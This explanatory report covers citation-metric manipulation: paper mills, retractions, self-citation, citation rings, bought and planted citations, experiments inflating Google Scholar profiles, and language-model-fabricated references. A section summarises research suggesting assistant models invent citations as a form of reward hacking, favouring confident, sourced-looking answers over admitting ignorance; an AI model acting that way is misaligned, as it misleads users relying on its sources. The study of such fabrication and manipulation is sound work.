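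Of the 385 citations that served as evidence in the larger study, 124 came after the retraction. Some of these are understandable, because months can pass between a reviewer's literature search and publication. That delay is a weak excuse for the 13 citations that came more than 500 days after retraction, the latest at 1,306 days.

Citation counts also don't measure the influence a mill paper can have through reviews that use it. Five reviews each used at least five mill papers, and other publications cited each review 16 to 23 times. Those citations don't count toward the mill papers' totals. The US government cited one of the five reviews in a January 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Tang and Cai did not test whether the mill papers had changed any review's conclusions, so the rule may still be well founded.

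### What a retraction changes

A retraction adds a warning to the record but normally leaves the article in place. In the usual procedure, as Oppenlaender (2026) describes it in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, the publisher changes the article's title, watermarks the PDF and posts a notice explaining the reason. The article stays in the reference lists of papers that have already cited it. In a removal, which is more severe, the publisher takes the article offline. The Association for Computing Machinery keeps the works it has removed in a private archive, so outsiders can't check what is there.

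A citation database then has to find the notice and connect it to the right article. Web of Science has flagged retracted articles since 2016 and has used Retraction Watch's data since 2022, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* (2025). Retraction Watch's staff search for notices every day, check publishers' websites and follow up on tips. As a result, the Retraction Watch database covered more retractions than either PubMed or Crossref, according to Candal-Pedreira and colleagues. Crossref bought the database in 2023 and made it free to use. Identifying the retractions that involve mills takes some interpretation, since some notices use euphemisms such as "third party editing service".

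Lists of retractions still differ. In *Mapping Academic Integrity*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026) counted over 9,000 retractions for 2025 using Amend, which collects notices from journals' websites. RetractBASE, which takes its bibliographic details from OpenAlex, gives 6,844 notices for the same year in its *2025 Annual report*. Estimates of the retracted share of Web of Science also differ. Clarivate put it at 0.04% of all indexed content, while Zhou and colleagues found 0.12% of articles and reviews published since 2000. Much of that difference probably comes from the denominators. But any indicator that leaves out retracted papers has to rely on one of these lists, so its value depends somewhat on which list is used.

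Publishers differ even more than databases. Oppenlaender found that the retraction rate ranged from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. This partly reflects how much fraud each publisher had let through and partly how hard it had looked for it. Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found a median of nearly two years between the publication of a mill paper and its retraction. By then its citations have often counted toward at least one impact factor, and an author may have used it to apply for promotion.

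### Clarivate's rule on retracted papers

Clarivate announced in May 2025 that it would exclude citations to and from retracted papers from the numerator of the impact factor. The rule took effect with the 2024 impact factors, released that June, and did not change earlier years' figures. It also covers three related journal measures, including the five-year impact factor. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) confirms that the exclusion still applied in the June 2026 release.

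The rule has had little effect so far. Clarivate's *The Upcoming Journal Citation Reports Release and Changes to Uphold Research Integrity* (2025) gives figures from a preview of the first release. The rule removed about 22,000 of more than 4.5 million citations, or 0.5%. About 10% of journals lost some citations, but only 1% had a different impact factor as a result, and for half of those the impact factor fell by 3% or less. Journals changed quartile within a subject category in 24 cases. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2025) that no journal lost its impact factor because of the rule.

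The timing of the calculation helps explain why so few citations were excluded. According to CityU Library's *Journal Citation Reports 2025 Is Now Out* (2025), the rule uses the retractions on record at 31 December. The 2024 impact factor counts citations made by papers published in 2024. If the cut-off is the end of that year, publishers have less than twelve months to retract a citing paper before its citations count. Retraction typically takes nearly two years, so most mill papers published in 2024 would be retracted too late. Publishers have more time to retract the cited papers, which were published in 2022 and 2023. Clarivate has seen signs that publishers are retracting papers faster, which would make the rule more effective.

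A hypothetical journal with 200 citable items and 600 citations has an impact factor of 600 ÷ 200 = 3.0. Mill papers in other journals account for 90 of the citations. If publishers retract all of these papers in time, Clarivate excludes the 90 citations under the rule, and the impact factor falls to 510 ÷ 200 = 2.55. If they retract only one in ten, and the citations are spread evenly among the papers, Clarivate excludes 9 citations and the impact factor is 591 ÷ 200 = 2.955, which still rounds to 3.0.

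The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026) reports on a study by Anna Abalkina and colleagues of 4,407 conference papers that suspected mills had advertised between 2021 and 2025. The engineering society IEEE published more than 2,000 of them and has retracted 66, or about 3%. In an earlier study of 712 problematic genetics papers, 97% remained uncorrected, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*. Of the articles with shared images that Richardson and colleagues found, 34% had been retracted, but most still count.

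The rule also gives journals mixed incentives, because retracted papers stay in the denominator. If the journal whose 20 well-cited mill articles raised its impact factor from 3.0 to 3.3 retracts all 20 in time, it loses their 120 citations but keeps the 20 items. Its impact factor drops to 540 ÷ 200 = 2.7, below the 3.0 it would have had without publishing them. This penalty gives editors a good reason to screen submissions carefully, but it also gives an editor who has just discovered a batch of mill papers a reason not to retract them.

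### Whether the distortion is negligible

Mill papers attract too few citations to change averages across large fields by much. Clarivate's rule removed only 0.5% of citations, and even ten times that would be 5%. Cancer research is one of the worst cases among large fields. If 8% of its papers came from mills, and each had twice as many citations as a genuine paper, the average for the field would be 8% too high. That error is noticeable, but small compared with the ordinary differences in citations between papers.

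Retraction rates can be much higher in small fields. Zhou and colleagues found that publishers had retracted 0.12% of papers overall, but 8.99% in the topic Clarivate classifies as human-computer interaction. In one of its subtopics, AI-enhanced learning, the rate was nearly 297 times the overall average, or about 35% of papers. These figures include retractions for every reason, and mass retractions can dominate the rate in a small topic. Still, a citation average for that subtopic would depend heavily on retracted papers.

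For a single journal, the average effect matters less than how close the journal is to a quartile boundary. Many institutions reward publication by quartile, so a change of a few hundredths in an impact factor can matter a great deal to a journal near a boundary. Clarivate's rule led to only 24 quartile changes, but about half were drops from the second quartile to the third. The rule could correct only for mill papers that publishers had already retracted.

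The effect can be largest for individual researchers. For example, a researcher whose seven genuine papers have 14, 10, 9, 7, 6, 3 and 2 citations has an h-index of 5. This researcher could buy the fifth author's place on five mill papers for about $2,100, at the median price in the advertisements that Richardson and colleagues collected. If each paper eventually reached 11 citations, the median that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found, the researcher's h-index would rise to 8. The 55 extra citations would barely change the average for a large field. If a journal later retracted one of the five papers and the database stopped counting it, the h-index would still be 7. Clarivate's rule would not make even that correction, because it applies to measures of journals and not to the h-index.

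## Self-citation, citation rings and bought citations

Buying authorship of a paper-mill article raises a researcher's h-index only if other papers cite the article. Some practices supply the citations directly. A self-citation is a citation between two papers that share an author. A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their citation counts. A bought citation is a reference that someone inserts in a paper for money, usually through a citation mill.

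Self-citation is a normal part of research and becomes a problem only in excess. Citation rings and bought citations are always improper because they are defined partly by their motive. They are also hard to prove, because a database records who cited whom but not why.

| Practice | Who cites | Who gains | What the citation network shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | The author or a co-author | The author and any co-authors of the cited paper | Each self-citation, if the database has matched names to people correctly, but not whether it was justified |
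| Citation ring | Members of the group | Every member | Heavy exchange of citations, which close colleagues can also produce |
| Bought citation | A third party, real or invented | The client and the client's co-authors | Sometimes large blocks of identical references, but never the payment |

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that software can detect self-citation and citation rings because the shape of the citation network defines both, whereas a purchase happens outside the network and leaves no certain trace in it. This somewhat overstates how well software can identify rings, since five specialists who work on the same rare disease will cite one another heavily whether or not they have an arrangement.

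### When self-citation is justified

Suppose a physicist invents a measuring technique and writes 15 papers about it before anyone else takes it up. Each paper rightly cites all the earlier ones, because there is no other literature on the subject. The first paper then has 14 self-citations, the second has 13, and so on down to none for the last, for a total of 105. These give the physicist an h-index of 7 before anyone else has cited the work.

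The simplest measure of this behaviour is a proportion:

self-citation share = self-citations ÷ all citations

The physicist's self-citation share is 100%. If other researchers adopt the technique and add 945 citations, the total rises to 1,050 and the share falls to 10%. A high share may therefore mean only that other researchers have not recognized the work yet.

The s-index applies the logic of the h-index to self-citations:

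s-index = the largest s for which an author has s papers with at least s self-citations each

The physicist's s-index is 7 before and after the technique catches on, because outside citations do not affect it. The s-index measures how much an author has self-cited, while the share measures how much of the author's reputation depends on self-citation. Neither measure can distinguish the physicist from someone who wrote 15 pointless papers and cited them all out of vanity, so somebody has to read the papers to tell the two apart.

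The result also depends on whose citations count as "self". The *Frequently Asked Questions* of a public database of top-cited scientists, which John Ioannidis and colleagues build from Scopus data, define the term broadly, so that if one of a paper's ten authors later cites it, that is a self-citation for all ten. If a researcher has 400 citations, with 60 from their own papers and another 60 from papers that former co-authors wrote without them, the self-citation share is 15% counting only the first group and 30% under the broad definition. The broad definition includes citations from co-authors who cite each other as a favour, but it also penalises people who work in large teams. The database gives percentiles for each discipline so users can compare researchers within a field.

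Extreme self-citation is most visible among researchers who rise very fast. In *Features and signals in precocious citation impact*, Ioannidis (2025) looked for authors who reached the top 2% of their subfield, or the top 100,000 in all of science, unusually soon after their first publication. He found 469 in 2023, including 66 extreme cases, and the numbers had grown strongly since 2017. The extreme cases were more likely than other top-cited authors to have high self-citation rates for their field, and to make the list only when self-citations were counted. Ioannidis points out that some early risers are outstanding scientists. The others may have used paper mills, citation rings, friendly editors or self-citation, often in combination, so counting self-citations alone will miss part of the problem.

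Incentives also appear to affect self-citation. *On the Vulnerability of Citation Metrics* (Smarsly, 2026) reviews research on how people manipulate these metrics, including a finding that civil engineering professors in Italy cited themselves noticeably more after the country introduced citation-based accreditation.

### Rings of authors and rings of journals

A citation ring can greatly raise its members' citation counts without any self-citation. Suppose ten researchers each publish four papers a year, none co-authored with another member, and each paper includes three references to every other member. Each member then gains 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 citations a year. Each paper contains only 27 such references, which may not look odd in a long bibliography.

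Peer review is another way to collect citations, because reviewers can ask authors to add references and authors have good reason to agree. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a paper on medical images that a Taiwanese engineer submitted to PLOS ONE in 2021. Both reviewers asked the engineer to cite two articles by the handling editor and two by one of the editor's collaborators. One reviewer linked to the collaborator's Google Scholar page and wrote, "Visit this profile and cite related papers." The engineer thought the articles were barely relevant but cited one, and the editor accepted the paper five days after receiving the revision.

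The economist Maria de los Ángeles Oviedo-García examined 31 public review reports from PLOS ONE and other journals that involved the same editor. The reviewers recommended the editor's own work 35 times and work by the editor's co-authors 79 times. Most journals keep their review reports confidential, so these are probably a small part of the total. PLOS dismissed the editor from its board in October 2024 and said in May 2026 that its investigation was still going on.

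The editor, a computer scientist, has an h-index of 75. David Robert Grimes, who analysed the figures for Retraction Watch, found that it rose from 10 to 27, then 50, then 69 in three successive years. Ioannidis, one of the most prolific authors in science, never gained more than 16 points in a year. However, Grimes's table appears to group citations by the year the cited papers came out, since it lists 239 citations for 87 papers from 2025 and 7,531 for 83 papers from 2022. If the h-index column works the same way, the jumps show how much each year's papers eventually added to the h-index, not how quickly the citations arrived.

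The editor admitted relying on collaborators as reviewers but denied any coordination, pressure or exchange of citations, and attributed the growth to hard work in fast-moving fields. A frequent co-author with a similar record also denied being part of a ring and suggested that having many collaborators might explain the numbers. Working in fast-moving fields could explain some of the growth, because surveys of fashionable topics attract many citations, but it does not explain the review reports. These are much stronger evidence than the h-index because they contain reviewers' requests for the citations, though they do not show that the editor told the reviewers what to write. Grimes accepts that no statistical test can prove manipulation and that unusual changes "have to be seen in context".

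Journals can form rings as well. Smarsly describes citation stacking, in which several journals agree to cite one another. A journal with 100 citable items and 150 citations has an impact factor of 1.5. If a partner journal publishes two review articles that each cite 40 of the first journal's recent papers, the impact factor rises to 230 ÷ 100 = 2.3. The first journal can cite the partner's papers in return, and neither journal's rate of self-citation goes up. An editor can get a similar effect alone by publishing editorials that cite the journal's own recent papers. These citations raise the impact factor, and the editorials add nothing to its denominator.

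The usual way to look for stacking is to compare the citations between two journals with the number that their size and field would predict. If one journal publishes 2% of the recent papers in a field, and another makes 2,000 references to recent papers in that field, the second should cite the first about 40 times. A count of 300 would need explaining, but the explanation may be innocent, since two journals devoted to the same narrow specialty will exceed any prediction based on the wider field. Using a narrower field for the comparison makes fewer innocent journals look suspicious, but a ring that dominates a small field may then look normal.

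### Experiments with invented authors

It is hard to prove that real researchers have manipulated their citation counts, so several teams have manipulated Google Scholar themselves to test whether it would detect this. If n documents all cite the same m works, each work gains n citations. If one person wrote all m works and had no citations before, their h-index becomes n or m, whichever is smaller.

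The first well-known case was Ike Antkare, a fictional computer scientist. Labbé's *One of the great stars in the scientific firmament* describes how a program that strings jargon together generated 100 articles under Antkare's name in 2010, each citing all 100. This should have given Antkare an h-index of 100, or 99 excluding each article's citation of itself. The actual h-index was 94, which ranked Antkare 21st on a list of the most cited scientists, behind Freud (183) but ahead of Einstein (84).

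Two years later, a group at the University of Granada tried something similar on real profiles. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) posted six documents by an invented author on a university website. They copied the text from their group's own web pages and ran it through Google Translate. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for an expected total of 774 citations. Google Scholar indexed the documents in less than a month. The table shows the three experimenters' profiles before and after. The later counts include a few genuine citations from the same period.

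| Researcher | Citations | h-index | i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

Each cited paper gained six citations, which affected the indicators very differently. The most established researcher's i10-index doubled, because six extra citations lift any paper that had between four and nine over the index's ten-citation threshold. The same researcher's h-index rose by only two, because many of the new citations went to papers already well above the h-index threshold or still well below it. The youngest researcher had four papers on the list, and all four now had enough citations to count, so their h-index rose from 1 to 4.

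The six documents added citations for 47 researchers, including co-authors who had no part in the experiment, and for papers in 51 journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues calculated that one Spanish journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th in Google's ranking of Spanish-language journals if Google had updated the ranking at that point. Google removed the invented author two days after the group announced the experiment. An earlier test document, which the group left out of its announcement, stayed in the index for weeks longer, so Google was probably reacting to the publicity and had not detected the fraud.

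In *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry* (2024), the metascientist Reese Richardson repeated the exercise with a pet cat. Richardson credited 12 computer-generated mathematics papers to Larry and had 12 more papers cite all of them, which should have produced 144 citations and an h-index of 12. Google Scholar missed one paper's worth of citations, so Larry ended up with 132 and an h-index of 11. The work took about an hour, plus two weeks of waiting for Google Scholar to update.

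Larry's citations were modeled on the work of a real business. Richardson had seen its advertisement, which showed before-and-after pictures of 18 apparent clients' profiles, 11 of which were still online. Many of the clients' citations came from nonsense papers under names such as Pythagoras and Galileo. Somebody had since deleted these papers from the site that hosted them, but Google Scholar still counted their references. Richardson found no sign that the business had raised its clients' counts in Scopus. A week after Larry made the news, Google Scholar removed his papers and citations but left the clients' citations in place.

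The trick worked in all these experiments, but most of the dramatic results involved authors who started with no citations. Smarsly tested an established profile, the author's own. Another researcher wrote two papers with the help of a language model, presented them at a workshop without outside peer review, and posted them online. One paper cited 50 of Smarsly's publications and the other cited 75. Google Scholar counted all of these citations, which, together with some others that arrived in the same weeks, raised the total from 2,555 to 2,715. The i10-index rose from 69 to 71, and the h-index stayed at 27. Smarsly says that the papers had scholarly reasons for their references, so this was not a clear case of fraud. Two documents can therefore easily change a senior researcher's citation total, but they hardly affect the h-index unless somebody aims the citations at papers just below the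 threshold.

### The New York University Abu Dhabi study

Unlike the earlier experimenters, Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi also searched real profiles for signs of manipulation and bought citations. They studied Google Scholar, the index used by most of the faculty in their survey who considered citations.

The team tested the preprint sites with an invented author, who worked at an invented university and listed "Fake News" as a research interest. ChatGPT wrote 20 papers on the subject, which cited only the invented author's work so that no real scientist would benefit. After the team posted them, the author's Google Scholar profile showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers would produce exactly these figures if each cited the other 19, but some of the references were to nonexistent papers attributed to the author, and Google Scholar created records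 for those too. Google never questioned the profile, which ranked 36th in the world for its chosen topic.

The pattern itself should have raised suspicion. Authors can normally cite only work that already exists, so 20 genuine papers written one after another could cite one another at most 190 times, which would give an h-index of 10. Papers that all cite one another must have appeared together or been changed after publication. Genuine companion papers sometimes do appear together, but rarely in groups of 20.

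When Authorea deleted the account and its papers, the citations stayed on Google Scholar. Anyone who looked at the profile later would have seen the citation total but could not have opened the deleted papers to check them.

The team then paid a few hundred dollars for 50 citations to the invented author. Within 40 days, five new papers had cited ten of the author's papers a total of 50 times. Four of the five appeared consecutively in the same special issue of a chemistry journal, although they dealt with political aspects of fake news. Two of the papers cited none of their listed references in the text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90% of theirs.

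The purchase showed that citations are for sale, but it would have done little for this author's h-index. If the 20 papers had 19 citations each and ten of them gained five more, the h-index would stay at 19 because the other ten would still have only 19 citations. A client with a weaker record would gain more. Fifty citations spread evenly over ten uncited papers would produce an h-index of 5.

Other people seemed to be customers as well. Three of the five papers cited the same 23 works by one author, and all five cited the same 18 works by another. The team compared the reference lists of every paper the journal published in the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors who received large, matching blocks of citations. In one cluster, eight papers cited the same 33 works by one person. Matches this large are very unlikely to arise by chance, though they do not show who paid.

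The team had come across the seller earlier, while investigating suspicious profiles of real researchers. From 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, the team kept the 1,016 authors whose citations had risen at least tenfold in a year, with that jump making up at least a quarter of their total. Even in this group, a single paper rarely cited the same person more than three times, but 114 of the authors had been cited 18 or more times by at least one paper. The team picked the five most extreme cases, excluding self-citations, and matched each with a similar researcher in the same field.

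Scopus lacked 96% of the citations that Google Scholar listed for the suspicious authors' peak years, compared with 43% for the matched authors. The team then read the ten papers that cited each author most. Of the 50 papers read for the five suspicious authors, 18 listed the author's work in the bibliography but never referred to it in the main text. One two-page paper mentioned a single source in its text but listed 29 works by one person in its bibliography. About a third of the articles citing these five authors were no longer available where they had first appeared.

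The five are examples, not a sample, so they cannot show how common the practice is. The 114 authors make up only about one in 14,000 of the profiles, but the filter was narrow and would miss anyone who bought citations gradually or whose citations came a few at a time from many papers.

Later evidence suggests that the trade has continued. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, followed an advertisement to a researcher whose yearly citations had risen from 135 to 1,223. Many of these citations came from two fake journals with 385 different articles between them. One article was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, and another, about building foundations, cited ten works of literary criticism by one author. About 3,000 references appeared in more than one article. From these, Richardson estimated that the operation had served dozens, possibly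 hundreds, of clients. Some irrelevant citations to the advertised researcher also came from journals in Web of Science, a selective index. An index of philosophy papers that had listed the two fake journals removed them within days of Richardson's post. Google Scholar had still not removed the purchased citations that Richardson had exposed a year earlier.

According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, paper mills are increasingly selling packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations, perhaps because authors who can get a free manuscript from a chatbot no longer need to buy one. Authors may still pay for citations because a chatbot can't easily get their work cited in other people's papers.

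### Measuring how concentrated citations are

Planted citations tend to arrive in large blocks because it takes less work to put 40 references in one paper than one reference in each of 40 papers. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed an indicator based on this habit:

citation concentration index = the largest n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times

If no paper cites an author more than once, the author's index is 1, however famous they are. In a random sample of 900 profiles, most authors had an index of 1, and the highest value was 25. The five suspicious authors had values from 23 to 45.

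In the case with a value of 45, 45 papers each cited the author 45 times, for a total of 2,025 citations in one year. The team examined ten of these papers in detail, and all ten cited the same 45 of the author's works. If the other 35 did too, each work gained 45 citations, and these papers alone gave the author an h-index of at least 45. The author's name was on none of the citing papers, so a check for self-citation would have found nothing.

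The index alone is unfair to very influential scientists, because papers in their field may routinely cite many of their works. Some Nobel laureates score above 40. The adjusted form takes account of the rest of the author's record:

adjusted index = concentration index × share of all the author's citations that come from papers citing the author at least n times

Here n is the author's concentration index. If the 2,025 citations make up 80% of the author's total, the adjusted index is 45 × 0.80 = 36. If the author has 20,250 citations altogether, the share is 10% and the adjusted index is 4.5.

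The team calculated the adjusted index for every scientist with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database that closed in 2021. The index was at least 2 for 14,441 scientists and at least 5 for 485. No Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists involved in public scandals over self-citation, peer review or publishing in their own journal all scored above 5.

The evidence that the index works is encouraging but thin. The five suspicious authors were bound to score highly because the team had chosen them for being cited many times by single papers. That leaves four scandals as evidence, and nobody has investigated the rest of the 485 to see how many did anything wrong. The database also left out documents on sites such as ResearchGate, where many planted citations come from, so the method might find more cases in a database that includes them.

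The physicist with 15 papers shows how an honest author can get a high score. Before anyone else takes up the technique, the last eight papers each cite at least seven earlier ones, so the concentration index is 7. Those eight papers supply 84 of the 105 citations, or 80%, so the adjusted index is 5.6, which is above the level of 5 that all four scandal cases exceeded. Once other researchers have added their 945 citations, a few at a time, the share drops to 8% and the adjusted index to 0.56. The measure is therefore least fair to pioneers early on, when a hiring committee is most likely to be assessing them. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that a high value is a warning sign and not proof of misconduct.

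Another possible sign is a low ratio of an author's citations to the square of their h-index. An h-index of h requires at least h² citations, so the ratio cannot fall below 1. In genuine records, a few famous papers have far more citations than the h-index needs, which raises the ratio. Hirsch found ratios of about 3 to 5 among physicists. Planted citations are more evenly spread, and the ratio is 1.05 for the invented Abu Dhabi author and 1.09 for Larry the cat. Ioannidis found extreme values more often among the fastest risers than among other top-cited authors.

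However, the ratio is ordinary for the computer scientist with an h-index of 75. The citations in Grimes's table add up to about 23,000, and 23,000 ÷ 75² is 4.1. Either that record is more natural than its critics think, or a ring that favours a few popular survey papers leaves a different pattern from a batch of fake papers. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for the top-cited scientists database sensibly advise users to treat such measures as hints and look for other evidence.

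### Planting citations to someone else

Most of the known schemes are weak evidence against the person who benefits, because anyone can cite a researcher without that researcher's agreement or even knowledge. Labbé noted in 2010 that the Antkare method would work just as well with a real person's name, either to promote or to discredit that person. Language models have made this easier, and two recent investigations show how hard it can be to find out who was responsible.

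In early 2025, Al-Sinani and Mitchell, two security researchers following new work on AI and hacking, kept receiving alerts about papers with almost no substance. In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025), they traced these papers to clusters on ResearchGate. Many had different authors but were published in the same month, repeated the same phrases and had nearly identical reference lists. Typically, the first author's name appeared almost nowhere else, and the second author had an active ResearchGate account. None of the papers they analysed contained an experiment or data. They concluded that a language model had written the papers, but they based this on reading them and had no record of how they were made.

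Al-Sinani and Mitchell tested ResearchGate with one machine-written paper of their own, which carried two notices saying it was an experiment. It cited at least three of the suspect papers, and their citation counts rose within 24 hours. ResearchGate had not removed the test paper by the time they reported the result. The test used a single paper over a short period, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out other reasons for the rise. They also identified a researcher whose Google Scholar indicators had grown because of such preprints, but stressed that this person may have benefited by accident, since they could not tell who had made the papers or why.

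The second investigation, described in Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, also began with an alert. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, opened a paper that cited her work and found a reworded copy of her preprint. None of the copy's six listed authors existed, though three had the same university affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The copy kept the preprint's argument but added many unrelated references.

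The largest share of these references went to one researcher in China. Liebel looked at a 2025 conference paper by this researcher, which had 91 citations at the time. Four came from publications of two established computing and engineering societies, and the rest came from preprint servers. On SSRN, Liebel found 15 fake papers that cited it and matched them to the genuine articles that somebody had reworded. Liebel also opened every arXiv article that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper, and none of them cited it. Those citations seem to have existed only in Google Scholar's index.

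The researcher in China denied any part in the scheme. The researcher reported first noticing the abnormal citations in November 2025, then closing their Google Scholar profile and asking SSRN and Authorea to withdraw the papers. They suspected an impersonator with the same spelling of their name. A postgraduate student in Australia, whom the first fake paper also cited often, denied involvement too and asked SSRN to remove that paper, warning that unrelated citations could damage the reputation of the person cited. SSRN's owner, Elsevier, has removed all 15 papers.

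The denials could be true, though a guilty person might say the same things and could easily ask for a removal once the questions start. The Granada group's six documents added citations for dozens of co-authors who did not know the experiment was under way. A mill might also cite uninvolved researchers to make its clients harder to pick out. Liebel and Baltes accept that someone could use a scheme like this to make a colleague look like a fraud. Some compilers of highly-cited lists exclude researchers with anomalous citation patterns, so a rival could do real harm this way.

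Better evidence would have to come from outside the citation network, such as payment records, messages between the parties or the account that uploaded the papers. Preprint sites hold the account details, but these may not identify anyone if the author is invented and the email address is a throwaway. A hiring committee can discount the citations without solving this problem. It could start by reading the four citations to the conference paper that came from established publications.

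## References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references describe works that nobody wrote, whereas citation rings and citation mills direct citations to documents that exist, even if some are nonsense. Language models have made fabricated references much more common. It is hard to say how common, because when software can't find a cited title, the cause may be fabrication or one of several ordinary faults.

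| Fault | Does the cited work exist? | Usual effect on citation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | No | None, unless a database creates an entry for the work |
| Misprint, such as a wrong year or page | Yes | The citation may fail to link to the work |
| Dead link | Yes, or it once did | None, if the database can match the title |
| Work that no index covers | Yes | None, because there is no record to add to |
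| Real paper cited for something it does not say | Yes | Counts like any other citation |

Sneaked references are a separate problem, since they appear only in a paper's metadata.

Studies differ in how they classify references that mix real and invented details. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to the Lancet, counts a reference as fabricated only if its title matches no publication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) also counts chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. A real title with an invented list of authors can therefore count as fabricated in İlter's paper but not in the letter, so their figures are not directly comparable.

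### Why language models invent references

A chatbot without a search tool composes plausible references from patterns in its training data, as the librarian Tay explains, instead of looking them up. It may reproduce the reference to a famous paper correctly because that reference appears many times in that data. For an obscure topic, it may have learned only what titles, authors and journals in the field usually look like.

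*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an answer of "I don't know". Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, computing and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which only predict text, and others had been trained further as assistants. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate sharply in the assistants but not in the base models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect.

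One explanation is that the assistants learned to produce answers that look well sourced because nobody checked the sources during training. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven, since a model that simply does what the user asks would behave the same way. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 36 documents from four commercial systems, where stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. An author who tells a chatbot to support every sentence with a source may therefore get more invented ones.

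How often language models invent references depends heavily on the model. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Overall, 55.4% of responses had a title that matched no publication. Among the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 did best partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

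Newer models are not always more reliable. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested successive ChatGPT models on drafting legal documents and reports that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best models from 2024. Neither this test nor the biomedical one covers the latest models, and the biomedical test excluded web search, which should help a great deal. These figures describe model output before anyone checks it, so they don't measure how many fabricated references reach print.

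### How chimeric references pass checks

In the test of 26 models, many references to real papers also contained errors. When a model gave a real title with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was correct only 51.7%. Typically the model named the right first author and invented the others.

İlter describes a published example involving Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues about language models that improve their own answers. A later survey cited it with the correct arXiv number, an invented list of authors, and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks titles would find a close match and might treat the extra words as a misprint, while one that checks identifiers would find a real paper on the right subject and approve the reference.

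Comparing the authors would expose this reference, but the method does not catch every chimeric reference. In İlter's study, automated author comparison flagged only two of nine. Five had titles so different from the originals that the search never found the real paper, so there were no authors to compare. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found a similar mixture in computing education research. Of the 30 fabricated references they confirmed, 17 combined a real title with false details, and all 17 included invented or wrong authors. An audit that looks only for nonexistent titles could therefore miss more than half of such references.

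### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They measured how the share of references they could not find changed after language models became popular, but did not try to prove that any particular reference was fake.

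1. They extracted each reference and identified its title.
2. They searched for the title in a combined copy of two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of the references.
3. They used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and to correct badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching record, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.
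5. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before 2023 and treated the excess as fabricated.

The last step, subtracting the earlier unmatched rate, is necessary because some real references always fail to match. Suppose 120 of every 10,000 references were unmatched before 2023, and 159 were unmatched in August 2025. The excess is 39 per 10,000, or 0.39%. The method estimates that about 39 of the 159 are fabricated, but it can't identify which ones.

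| Archive | Source of the reference lists | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Authors' source files for 60.9% of papers, PDFs for the rest | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Structured records from the server | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Metadata from Crossref | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | A 10% sample of recent articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

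The team extended these trends to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which find references automatically, may explain the delay. Slow journal publication could explain it for PubMed Central, but preprints appear much faster.

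Existing checks remove few fabricated references. One study compared accepted arXiv papers with 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references, but there were so many more accepted papers that they contained 78.8% of the fabricated references. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

Peer review seems to have removed an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The share of true fabrications that remained may be lower, because some unmatched references are to real works that the search missed, and authors had no reason to remove those. In PubMed Central, the least influential tenth of journals had the highest rates and the most influential tenth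 had the lowest. Among the journals in between, rates were not clearly related to influence.

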